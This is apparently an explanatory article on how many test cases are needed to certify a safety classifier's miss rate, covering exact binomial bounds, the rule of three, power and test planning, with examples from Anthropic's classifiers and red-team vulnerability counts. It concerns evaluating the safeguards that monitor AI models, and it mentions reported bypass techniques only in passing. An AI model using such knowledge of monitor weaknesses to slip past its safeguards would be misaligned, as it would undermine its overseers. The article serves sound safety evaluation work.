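# How many test cases are needed to certify a safety classifier's failure rate

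## Miss rates, targets and what a certificate says

A safety classifier is a program that labels requests to an AI system, or the system's outputs, as harmful or harmless, usually to block the harmful ones. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their models to keep users from getting help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 harmful prompts and it flags all 100. What can the developer claim?

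A useful claim about a safety classifier puts a limit on how often it fails and states how far to trust that limit. If the classifier catches all 100 harmful prompts in a test, the limit is a little under 3 percent at the customary 95 percent confidence. The result doesn't show that the classifier catches everything, because one that misses one harmful prompt in every hundred would still get through such a test without a miss about 37 percent of the time. Reporting only that it caught these 100 would be accurate, but of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the model behind it. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one miss in a thousand needs a much larger test, and working out how large requires knowing exactly what the claim means.

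### Two errors and one threshold

Most safety classifiers compute a score that rises with how harmful the text looks, and flag the text when the score reaches a threshold that the developer chooses. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier fails to flag. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more text, both harmful and harmless, so the miss rate falls and the false alarm rate rises. A low miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known, because a classifier that flagged every request would have a miss rate of zero.

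Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went some way towards that extreme in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. Its announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it did so because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the biology classifier on rewritten rules, and the number of biology requests the system diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. For cybersecurity, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign so that fewer harmful ones get past.

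Moving a classifier's threshold can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other, whereas a better classifier may reduce both. The August update seems to have changed both the threshold and the classifier, since Anthropic reports a shifted boundary and a finer separation of benign from risky queries. Either change would have invalidated an earlier certificate, because test results apply only to one version of a classifier at one threshold.

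Developers can set a classifier's threshold by targeting either its false alarm rate or its miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose thresholds at which the classifiers would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. This roughly fixes the false alarm rate but does not set the miss rate. In a later design, a first classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The team set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming (testing by people or programs that try to make a safeguard fail), and accepted that about a tenth of all traffic would go on to the second.

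### Different denominators

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a classifier fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless requests has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Its overall error rate is also about 0.1 percent, which barely reflects the misses. A program that never flagged anything would have an overall error rate of 0.01 percent, ten times lower, despite missing every harmful request. Only harmful cases count towards a test of the miss rate, so a developer can run a classifier over a great deal of ordinary traffic and learn almost nothing about what it misses.

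Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, argue that failure records should include the type of each failure. Their example is a log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. The log contains two false alarms and two misses, which is only one miss per 25,000 decisions. But if only 200 of those decisions had called for an intervention, the monitor's miss rate would be one in a hundred.

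Published figures need the same care. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic later described this as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which is nearly right because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, but the sample was drawn from all traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks across all sessions, so it is neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate.

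Red-team results use a third kind of denominator, the number of attack queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-team queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The ratio of vulnerabilities to queries is a fair measure of how hard attackers had to work, but it cannot be converted into the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through.

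### The observed rate and the true rate

A classifier is tested on *n* harmful cases and misses *k* of them. Its observed miss rate is *k*/*n*, which is zero in the opening example. Its true miss rate, *p*, is the share it would miss across the whole target population, which is the set of harmful cases the claim covers, together with their frequencies. If a classifier catches every plainly worded request and misses every encoded one, its true miss rate is the proportion of encoded requests in the population. Two developers who assume different proportions will therefore report different rates for the same classifier.

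*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in an AI benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), compares language models on hard science questions and finds wider margins of uncertainty for generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. The distinction is clearest for a classifier that always gives the same text the same label. Running it once on a fixed list of prompts establishes its exact miss rate on that list, so the only uncertainty is how close that rate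 is to the miss rate in the population.

Statistics can extend a test result to a population only if the test cases came from that population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why with a counterexample. Suppose all the failures occur on one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test of any feasible size then finds no failures, while the system fails most of the time in deployment. Without some assumption linking the two populations, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the deployment failure rate.

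### Certification as a hypothesis test

The target rate, *p0*, is the highest miss rate that the developer wants the certificate to allow, for instance 0.001. A certificate is a statement that the classifier's true miss rate, *p*, is at most *p0* for a named population, made by a procedure with a known probability of certifying wrongly. Statisticians treat such a procedure as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, a default claim that stands until the data contradict it strongly enough, is that *p* exceeds *p0*. The developer earns the certificate by rejecting that hypothesis. A certificate is false if *p* does exceed *p0*, and α is the maximum probability of a false certificate that the procedure permits, commonly 5 percent.

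The null hypothesis should be that the classifier is inadequate, which puts the burden of proof on the party that makes the claim and can pay for more test cases. If the test instead assumed the classifier was adequate and looked for evidence against it, a developer would do best by testing as little as possible. For example, a classifier that misses 5 percent of harmful requests, fifty times the target of one in a thousand, would get through ten cases without a miss about 60 percent of the time, and the tester would have found nothing against it. With inadequacy as the null hypothesis, a test that small is not enough for a certificate.

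Medicine and psychology have long used the same arrangement for claims that an effect is negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, explains that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, since the study may have been too small. An equivalence test therefore starts from the hypothesis that the effect is too large to ignore, and researchers conclude that it is negligible only if the data rule that hypothesis out. *Available Guardrails* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The method picks candidate thresholds on one set of labelled data and tests them on a fresh, independent set. It can issue a false certificate only if it rejects a true null hypothesis, and it caps the probability of that error in advance.

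The same procedure can be described using an upper confidence bound, which is a number computed from the test data by a method whose result falls below the true miss rate at most a stated share of the time (5 percent for a 95 percent bound). The developer may issue the certificate when the bound is no higher than *p0*. The two descriptions agree because the bound is the upper limit of the miss rates that the test has not ruled out. So the developer with 100 clean cases can certify a target of 3 percent but not one of 1 percent. The classifier may still meet the 1 percent target, but the test has not settled whether it does.

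### What 95 percent confidence means

Confidence is one minus α, and it describes the procedure over repeated tests. At 95 percent confidence, if testers repeatedly ran the procedure on a classifier that fails the target, drawing new cases each time, at most 5 percent of the runs would end in a certificate. The 95 percent is not the probability that a particular computed bound is above the true rate, because that bound is already either above it or below it.

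Testing at 95 percent confidence does not guarantee that 95 percent of certified classifiers meet the target. Suppose 900 of 1,000 classifiers fail the target and 100 meet it. Each failing classifier has up to a 5 percent chance of passing the test, so up to 45 of them may be certified. If classifiers that meet the target pass half the time, about 50 of those will be certified too. Nearly half of all the certificates could then be false, even though every test worked as specified.

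*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured this gap. It certified selections of recorded data for training controllers safely, with a permitted false-certificate probability of 10 percent, and repeated the procedure on 2,000 fresh draws of the calibration data (the labelled cases the procedure uses). For every task and sample size, at most 7.8 percent of draws produced a false certificate, which is within the 10 percent limit. However, the share of issued certificates that were wrong ranged from 7 percent on one task to nearly all on tasks where fewer than one draw in twenty produced a certificate. The guarantee does not cover this share, which is what matters to someone who holds a certificate.

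A Bayesian analysis calculates the second number directly. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing how plausible each miss rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that this classifier meets the target. That probability depends on the prior, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree about which prior to use.

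### What a complete claim names

A complete claim states the target rate, the confidence, the population, and the rule the tester used to sample cases and decide when to stop. Patra and Jha's general licensing rule is that a result supports a claim only when the claim, the way the study was run and the method's guarantee fit together. The stopping rule matters because a tester who keeps going until the results look good has a different risk of false certification from one who fixed *n* beforehand, even if both end with identical data.

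In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that a new classifier blocks one reported bypass technique in "over 99% of cases". This gives a rate and, more or less, a population, but no confidence level, number of cases or sampling rule, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure is based on 200 attempts or 200,000. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems that act on physical equipment, is much more explicit. Its safety statement, fixed in advance, requires the exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the rate at which the system wrongly admits a component to be at most 0.20. The sampling unit is the distinct physical component, and the paper describes 0.20 as a tolerance for that experiment only.

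It matters whether a failure rate is stated per prompt or per response. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore bound the share of prompts that led to any harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, and responses are what users receive.

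The standard calculations assume that test cases are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every case is drawn from the same population with the same probabilities, and "independent" means that, once the true miss rate is known, the result on one case tells the tester nothing more about the result on the next. Drawing cases at random from the whole target population, with each kind of harmful request represented in proportion to its frequency, and returning each case before the next draw would meet both conditions. Salako and Muhammad treat each observation as a single use of the classifier, drawn from a stable pattern of use. They add that successive uses may depend on one another, so the assumption holds only approximately at best. Test sets that people write by hand or expand from a few templates usually fit it even less well, since a hundred rewordings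 of one prompt provide much less information than a hundred separate draws.

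## Exact bounds from a fixed test

In a fixed-sample test, the developer sets the number of test cases and the passing rule before seeing any result. If the cases are independent draws from the target population, the number needed can be calculated from the target failure rate, the confidence level and the number of misses the passing rule allows.

### A test with no misses

The simplest passing rule allows no misses at all. A classifier with miss rate *p* catches any one harmful case with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all *n* independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as *p* rises. Among the classifiers that fail the target, those only just above *p0* therefore have the best chance of slipping through, and their chance is practically (1 − p0)ⁿ. Setting that equal to α, the permitted probability of a false certificate, and taking logarithms gives

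n = ln α / ln(1 − p0),

rounded up to a whole number. For a 1 percent target at 95 percent confidence, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.99 is −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the test needs 299 cases.

| Target miss rate | Cases needed at 95% confidence, no misses | Cases needed at 99% confidence, no misses | 3/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |
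| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30,000 |

A miss-rate target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many cases. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent adds only about 54 percent to the test and cuts α, the permitted probability of a false certificate, to a fifth. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade a stricter target against higher confidence. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, points out that these involve different risks, since the miss rate concerns future use of the system, while α concerns the chance of drawing a wrong conclusion from the test data. He knew of no research on how to balance the two.

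Solving the same equation for the miss rate instead of the number of cases gives an upper confidence bound of 1 − α^(1/n) after *n* cases without a miss. For 100 cases at 95 percent confidence, the bound is 2.95 percent, the "little under 3 percent" of the opening example.

### The rule of three

When *p0* is small, ln(1 − p0) is about −p0. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p0, or equivalently, an upper bound of about 3/n. This is the rule of three. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

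The rule became known through medicine, where doctors often have to judge a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand drew attention to it in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They called 3/n the "maximum risk", which is too strong because the true risk can exceed a 95 percent bound. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) observed that clinical studies without adverse events did not commonly report a confidence interval, and that the usual approximate methods could not supply one.

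In small tests the rule overstates the bound. For ten cases without a miss, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact formula gives 25.9 percent. For two, the rule gives an impossible 150 percent. At 30 cases the figures are 10 and 9.5 percent, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for tests larger than that. Jovanovic and Levy examined the rule in *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), and Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*. In terms of misses, their version replaces 3/n with 1 − e^(−3/n), which gives 25.9 percent for ten cases. The difference matters little for certifying classifiers, because the rule always errs on the cautious side and, for a target of one in a thousand, requires only five more cases than necessary.

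Some analysts use a riskier shortcut. After *n* trials with no failures, they assume the next trial will fail and report a failure rate of 1/(n + 1). For 299 clean cases this gives 0.33 percent, a third of the 95 percent bound. Scholz accepts 1/(n + 1) as a rough, somewhat cautious estimate of the rate, but calculates that as an upper bound it has only about 63 percent confidence.

### Allowing some misses

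A passing rule can allow misses if the test is larger. The number of misses, *X*, in *n* independent cases follows the binomial distribution, under which the probability of *k* or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases the classifier misses. When *k* = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the earlier formula.

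Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn this into a bound by a method called inverting a test. Scholz sets out the steps. For a candidate miss rate, say 2 percent, one calculates the probability of seeing *k* or fewer misses if that were the true rate. The test rejects the candidate if this probability is α or less. One then repeats the test for every other rate between 0 and 1. Because the probability of *k* or fewer misses falls steadily as the rate rises, the test rejects every rate above a single boundary and none below it. That boundary, the rate at which the probability equals exactly α, is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

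The bound falls below the true miss rate only if the test rejects that rate, which happens with probability at most α. Statisticians call the bound exact because this guarantee holds for any true miss rate, even when *n* is small.

The bound is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which any statistics package and most spreadsheets can compute without trying the candidates one by one. Scholz gives a check case with 12 events in 1,600 trials, where the observed rate is 0.75 percent and the 95 percent upper bound is 1.21 percent. A classifier with that record could not be certified at 1 percent, even though its observed rate is below that target.

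The table shows how many cases the developer needs at 95 percent confidence for each number of misses allowed.

| Misses allowed | Cases for a 1% target | Highest passing observed rate, 1% target | Cases for a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 7,752 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | 16,959 |

For the 1 percent target, allowing the first miss adds 174 cases, the second 155 and the third 145. The increments shrink towards 100 because the observed miss rate has to be far below the target to pass a small test but can be close to it in a very large one. The developer has to choose a row before the test begins, because planning for 299 cases, seeing one miss and carrying on to 473 gives a higher risk of a false certificate than either row allows.

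Evaluators of AI systems already use this bound. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. The test counts an episode as a failure if the software misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and accepts the software only if the bound is within the buyer's limit. To keep the episodes independent, the test restarts the simulator each time from a newly drawn state with new random noise. Independence is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a collection of harmful prompts.

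### One-sided claims and two-sided intervals

A certificate gives only an upper bound on the miss rate, because nobody needs assurance that the classifier misses at least some share of harmful requests. But statistical software usually reports two-sided intervals by default, and developers can easily read the wrong number from them.

A two-sided 95 percent interval splits its permitted 5 percent error equally, so it may lie entirely below the true rate 2.5 percent of the time and entirely above it another 2.5 percent. Scholz explains that these probabilities add because the two errors cannot happen together. The upper end of the interval is therefore a 97.5 percent bound. For a test with no failures in n cases, this bound is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided 95 percent bound. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) gives the two-sided Clopper–Pearson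 interval for no events in 100 trials as 0 to 3.62 percent, while the one-sided bound from the same data is 2.95 percent.

A developer who reads the certificate off the two-sided 95 percent interval will need 368 clean cases for a 1 percent target, or 3,688 for 0.1 percent, about 23 percent more than necessary. This wastes test cases but is safe. A more serious error is to compute a 95 percent lower bound and a 95 percent upper bound and report the pair as a 95 percent interval, because the pair only supports a claim of 90 percent confidence. A two-sided 90 percent Clopper–Pearson interval gives the right bound, since its upper end is the 95 percent upper bound that the certificate needs. It helps to check which kind of bound was published before comparing classifiers, since this difference alone can put the bounds about a fifth apart for two classifiers with identical clean tests.

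### Normal approximations

Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. It takes the observed rate, p̂ = k/n, and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results tend to follow. When there are no misses, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so if the Wald interval is taken literally, a single case would be enough to certify any target.

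Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how such intervals perform in small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each of the 80,000 test sets, they computed intervals by several methods and checked whether each interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent Wald intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also fell short of 95 percent. On real results from a benchmark with 20 questions, some Wald intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 1, and others shrank to a single point.

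The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem for a good safety classifier. The simulation averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a good classifier's miss rate is very close to zero, where the approximation is worst. McGrath and Burke note that if an event has probability one in a thousand, more than 90 percent of samples of size 100 or fewer will contain no events. Each of those samples gives a Wald interval of zero width that excludes the true rate, so the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate less than 10 percent of the time.

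The Wald interval, which relies on the normal approximation, can be unreliable for low miss rates even when a test has thousands of cases. Bowyer and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable for benchmarks of that size, which is sensible for accuracies in the middle of the range. For miss rates, the expected number of misses matters more than the number of cases, and 2,995 cases at a miss rate of one in a thousand produce only about three misses. At that size, a one-sided 95 percent Wald bound would certify the 0.1 percent target with zero or one miss. A classifier just above the target would then be certified about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. GS and colleagues also reject the Wald interval for safety certification because it behaves erratically near 0 and 1.

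### Wilson, Jeffreys and Hoeffding

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are better approximations. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, also relies on the normal curve, but it computes the margin from each candidate miss rate instead of the observed one, so it keeps a sensible width when there are no misses. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1, and takes the bound from the posterior. A Bayesian analysis can also start from a uniform prior, which treats all miss rates as equally plausible before the test.

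Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is at most the observed average plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). If the test has no misses, the developer needs ln(1/α)/(2p0²) cases to certify a failure rate of at most p0.

The table compares all of these as one-sided 95 percent bounds. The last column gives the probability that a classifier with a failure rate just above the 0.1 percent target would pass a test of the size in the previous column.

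| Method | Clean cases for 1% | Clean cases for 0.1% | Actual probability of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 191 | 1,920 | 14.6% |
| Wilson | 268 | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | 1,497,867 | practically zero |

The Jeffreys and Wilson bounds require fewer test cases but carry a higher risk of a false certificate. With Jeffreys, that risk is nearly three times the permitted 5 percent. A Bayesian could answer that the Jeffreys bound is meant to describe what to believe after the test, given the prior, rather than to limit that risk. But then the bound's justification depends on the choice of prior, and the two supposedly neutral priors in the table give requirements that differ by more than 1,000 cases for the same target. *The Role of Informative Priors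 in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) also criticizes the conflicting advice from such priors, and argues for using real prior information instead.

The uniform prior comes within one case of the exact method because the Clopper–Pearson interval is essentially the uniform-prior interval without the prior's contribution (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). For an upper bound, that contribution amounts to one additional clean case. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide and recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior instead. For an upper bound on a rare failure, however, their Bayesian option and the exact bound are practically the same.

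Hoeffding's inequality requires about 50 times as many test cases as the exact bound for a 1 percent target, and 500 times as many for 0.1 percent. Its requirement grows with the square of 1/p0, so making the target ten times stricter makes the test a hundred times larger. The requirement is this large because the inequality has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which has a variance of 0.25. A miss that happens once in a thousand cases has a variance of about 0.001, but this smaller variance doesn't reduce the number Hoeffding's formula gives. Hoeffding's inequality is a reasonable tool for graded scores, where the binomial distribution doesn't apply. GS and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson for failures and Hoeffding for rewards. A classifier either flags a case or misses it, so a developer certifying a miss rate can use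 the binomial distribution.

### A regulatory proposal that uses Hoeffding's inequality

This choice of inequality now arises in proposals for regulation. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that the European Union's AI Act and similar rules require high-risk systems to be safe without giving a number for acceptable risk or a method for checking it. They propose certification in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer must then show, by statistical testing without access to the model's internals, that an upper bound on the failure rate does not exceed that probability.

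The testing stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many random changes to one input and, for each change, records the highest score the model gives to a wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a change would cause an error. gRoMA averages these probabilities over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

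Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a target borrowed from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation, at 99 percent confidence. They write that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but they do not report the figure. If the target is treated as a rate per test case, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases without a failure, which would take 73 years at a billion tests a second. The exact formula requires 4.6 billion, 500 million times fewer. Both calculations skip a step, because the aviation target is a rate per hour and would first have to be converted to a rate per input, which is what the test measures.

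In its discussion of limitations, the gRoMA paper calls Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative" and warns that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough but cannot be certified. Testers can avoid most of this problem when each outcome is a plain pass or fail. gRoMA averages fractions, to which the binomial bound does not directly apply. But a tester could draw one input at random, alter it once at random and record whether the model fails, then repeat this with a new input each time. The number of failures would follow a binomial distribution, and the exact bound would hold without assuming a normal distribution.

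Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normally distributed, as often happens when language models receive text with random typing errors. In one such test, the method's estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. They present this as a sign of accuracy, which it is for a failure rate of around 5 percent, but an error of that size is larger than a target of 0.1 percent. The first stage of their proposal, in which an authority publicly fixes the target and the inputs, does not depend on their estimation method, so the authority could require a Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

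### Are exact bounds too cautious?

Many statisticians advise against Clopper–Pearson intervals, including Agresti and Coull in *Approximate Is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (1998). They object to the intervals' coverage, the share of repeated tests in which an interval contains the true rate. Because misses come in whole numbers, an exact 95 percent interval usually cannot use its full 5 percent of permitted error, so its coverage is often well above 95 percent and the interval is wider than necessary. These critics prefer coverage that averages 95 percent over all possible rates, even if it falls below that for some.

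Thulin calculated that the two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is on average about 1/n longer than the Jeffreys interval, where n is the number of test cases. To get an expected length of five percentage points, a researcher needs about 40 more cases with the exact method than with Jeffreys. The gap can be larger for rare events. McGrath and Burke calculate that estimating a rate of one in a thousand to within 40 percent of its value takes about 34,000 cases with Clopper–Pearson and 25,000 with Wilson.

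This is a fair case for using the shorter intervals to report a model's accuracy on a benchmark. A certificate, however, needs a guarantee that holds for each classifier that fails the target, and good average coverage across all conceivable miss rates doesn't provide one. The critics defend averaging on the grounds that coverage is usually worst near 0 and 1, which they consider an uninteresting part of the range, but it is the only part of interest for safety classifiers. Thulin found that with 250 cases and true rates from 1 to 99 percent, the coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals fell as low as 88 percent for Jeffreys and 93 percent for Wilson. Even with 2,000 cases, neither had a minimum above 94 percent. An analyst can widen an approximate interval until its worst-case coverage reaches 95 percent, but this generally makes it less efficient than Clopper–Pearson. In one of Thulin's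 examples, the corrected Jeffreys interval needed 186 more cases. He notes that some regulators require exact intervals because these rule out any shortfall in coverage. Scholz prefers exact intervals for accidents and defects, and treats any surplus coverage as an additional precaution.

The extra cases calculated by Thulin and by McGrath and Burke are also for estimation, which aims for a narrow interval around the true rate. Certification only requires showing that the rate is below a limit, so 2,995 clean cases can suffice for a target of one in a thousand, while measuring such a rate takes tens of thousands. McGrath and Burke cite a 2007 result by Krishnamoorthy and Peng that, in one-sided tests of this kind, the Wilson and exact methods need the same number of cases if the tester controls the probabilities of both wrongly passing and wrongly failing.

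A developer can also avoid most of the excess caution by choosing the test size well. For a 1 percent target, a test of 299 cases with no misses allowed gives a borderline classifier, one that misses exactly 1 percent of harmful cases, a 4.95 percent chance of passing, close to the permitted 5 percent. With 400 cases the rule still allows no misses, and the chance drops to 1.8 percent. With 472 it is 0.9 percent, and one more case would let the developer allow a miss. The test is least overcautious at sizes where the rule first allows zero, one or two misses (299, 473 and 628 cases) and most overcautious just below the next such size. No other formula can lower the 299-case minimum, because a borderline classifier has a slightly more than 5 percent chance of getting through 298 cases without a miss, so certifying on that result would break the guarantee. Meeting this minimum does not ensure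 that a classifier good enough to deserve the certificate would pass.

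## The chance that a good classifier passes

The smallest valid test for a 0.1 percent miss rate uses 2,995 cases and allows no misses. Classifiers that meet that target often fail it. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05 percent, half the target, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the target, passes about 74 percent of the time. These probabilities are the test's power, and a high confidence level does not guarantee high power.

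A developer whose good classifier fails by bad luck will be tempted to test it again, but repeated attempts raise the risk of a false certificate. A larger test that allows a few misses is the better remedy. Every test in this table certifies a 0.1 percent target at 95 percent confidence, and the last three columns give its power at three true miss rates.

| Misses allowed | Cases | Power at 0.01% | Power at 0.02% | Power at 0.05% |
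|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 12 | 19,439 | over 99% | over 99% | 82% |

If a classifier's true failure rate is a tenth of the target, allowing one miss raises its chance of passing from 74 to 92 percent but requires 1,747 more test cases. A classifier with half the target failure rate needs 19,439 cases, about six and a half times the minimum, to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

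### Choosing the number of cases and misses

A developer planning a test needs the target *p0*, the permitted false-certificate probability α, a desired power (often 80 percent) and an assumed true miss rate, *p1*. The steps are:

1. Start with *k* = 0 and find the smallest *n* for which a classifier at *p0* has a probability of at most α of missing *k* or fewer cases.
2. For the same *n* and *k*, calculate the probability that a classifier at *p1* misses *k* or fewer. This is the power.
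3. If the power is too low, raise *k* by one and repeat.
4. Fix *n* and *k* before running the test.

The assumed rate can come from development data, as long as the certification test uses different data. If the assumed rate is wrong, the certificate is still valid, because α depends only on *p0*, but the test's power can be much lower than planned. A developer who assumes a failure rate of one tenth of the target and runs 4,742 cases has a 31 percent chance of passing if the true rate is half the target.

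*Available Guardrails* proves that this calculation is exact, and calls the power "certificate availability". Requiring the Clopper–Pearson bound to be at or below *p0* amounts to setting a maximum number of misses, *k*, so

power = Σ C(n, i) p1ⁱ (1 − p1)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

In 432 simulated settings, the predicted and observed passing rates differed by an average of 0.07 percentage points.

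A formula based on the normal distribution gives a quick estimate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses it to plan tests of obstacle detection for automated trains. In the symbols used here, it is

n ≈ [z₁ √(p0(1 − p0)) + z₂ √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for an α of 5 percent and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. For a classifier at half the 0.1 percent target, it gives about 20,050 cases, 3 percent more than the exact answer. For one at a tenth of the target it gives about 4,500, which is too few, since a test that allows one miss needs 4,742. The formula is useful for budgeting, but the final *n* and *k* should come from the exact calculation.

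Adding cases can reduce power. Between 2,995 and 4,741 cases, the rule still allows no misses, so each additional case is another chance to fail. Over that range, the power for a classifier whose failure rate is half the target falls from 22 to 9 percent, then jumps to 31 percent at 4,742, when the rule first allows a miss. To account for these drops, Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, accepts a sample size only if the power is at least 80 percent at that size and at each of the next nine. A tester who collects the largest of those ten can discard up to nine faulty cases and still have at least 80 percent power, as long as the decision to discard doesn't depend on the classifier's results.

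Bayizere was planning the evaluation of a program that sorts patients' written messages by urgency. The program must recognise more than 91 percent of critical cases in each language. The test needs 145 critical cases per language if the true rate is 97 percent, 365 if it is 95 percent, and 1,535 if it is 93 percent. The program must also label fewer than 1 percent of critical cases as routine. A test of 368 critical cases could show this if none were labelled routine, using the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval, but a program with a true rate of 0.2 percent would pass only 48 percent of the time. Bayizere's plan is to use 720 cases.

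### The margin below the target

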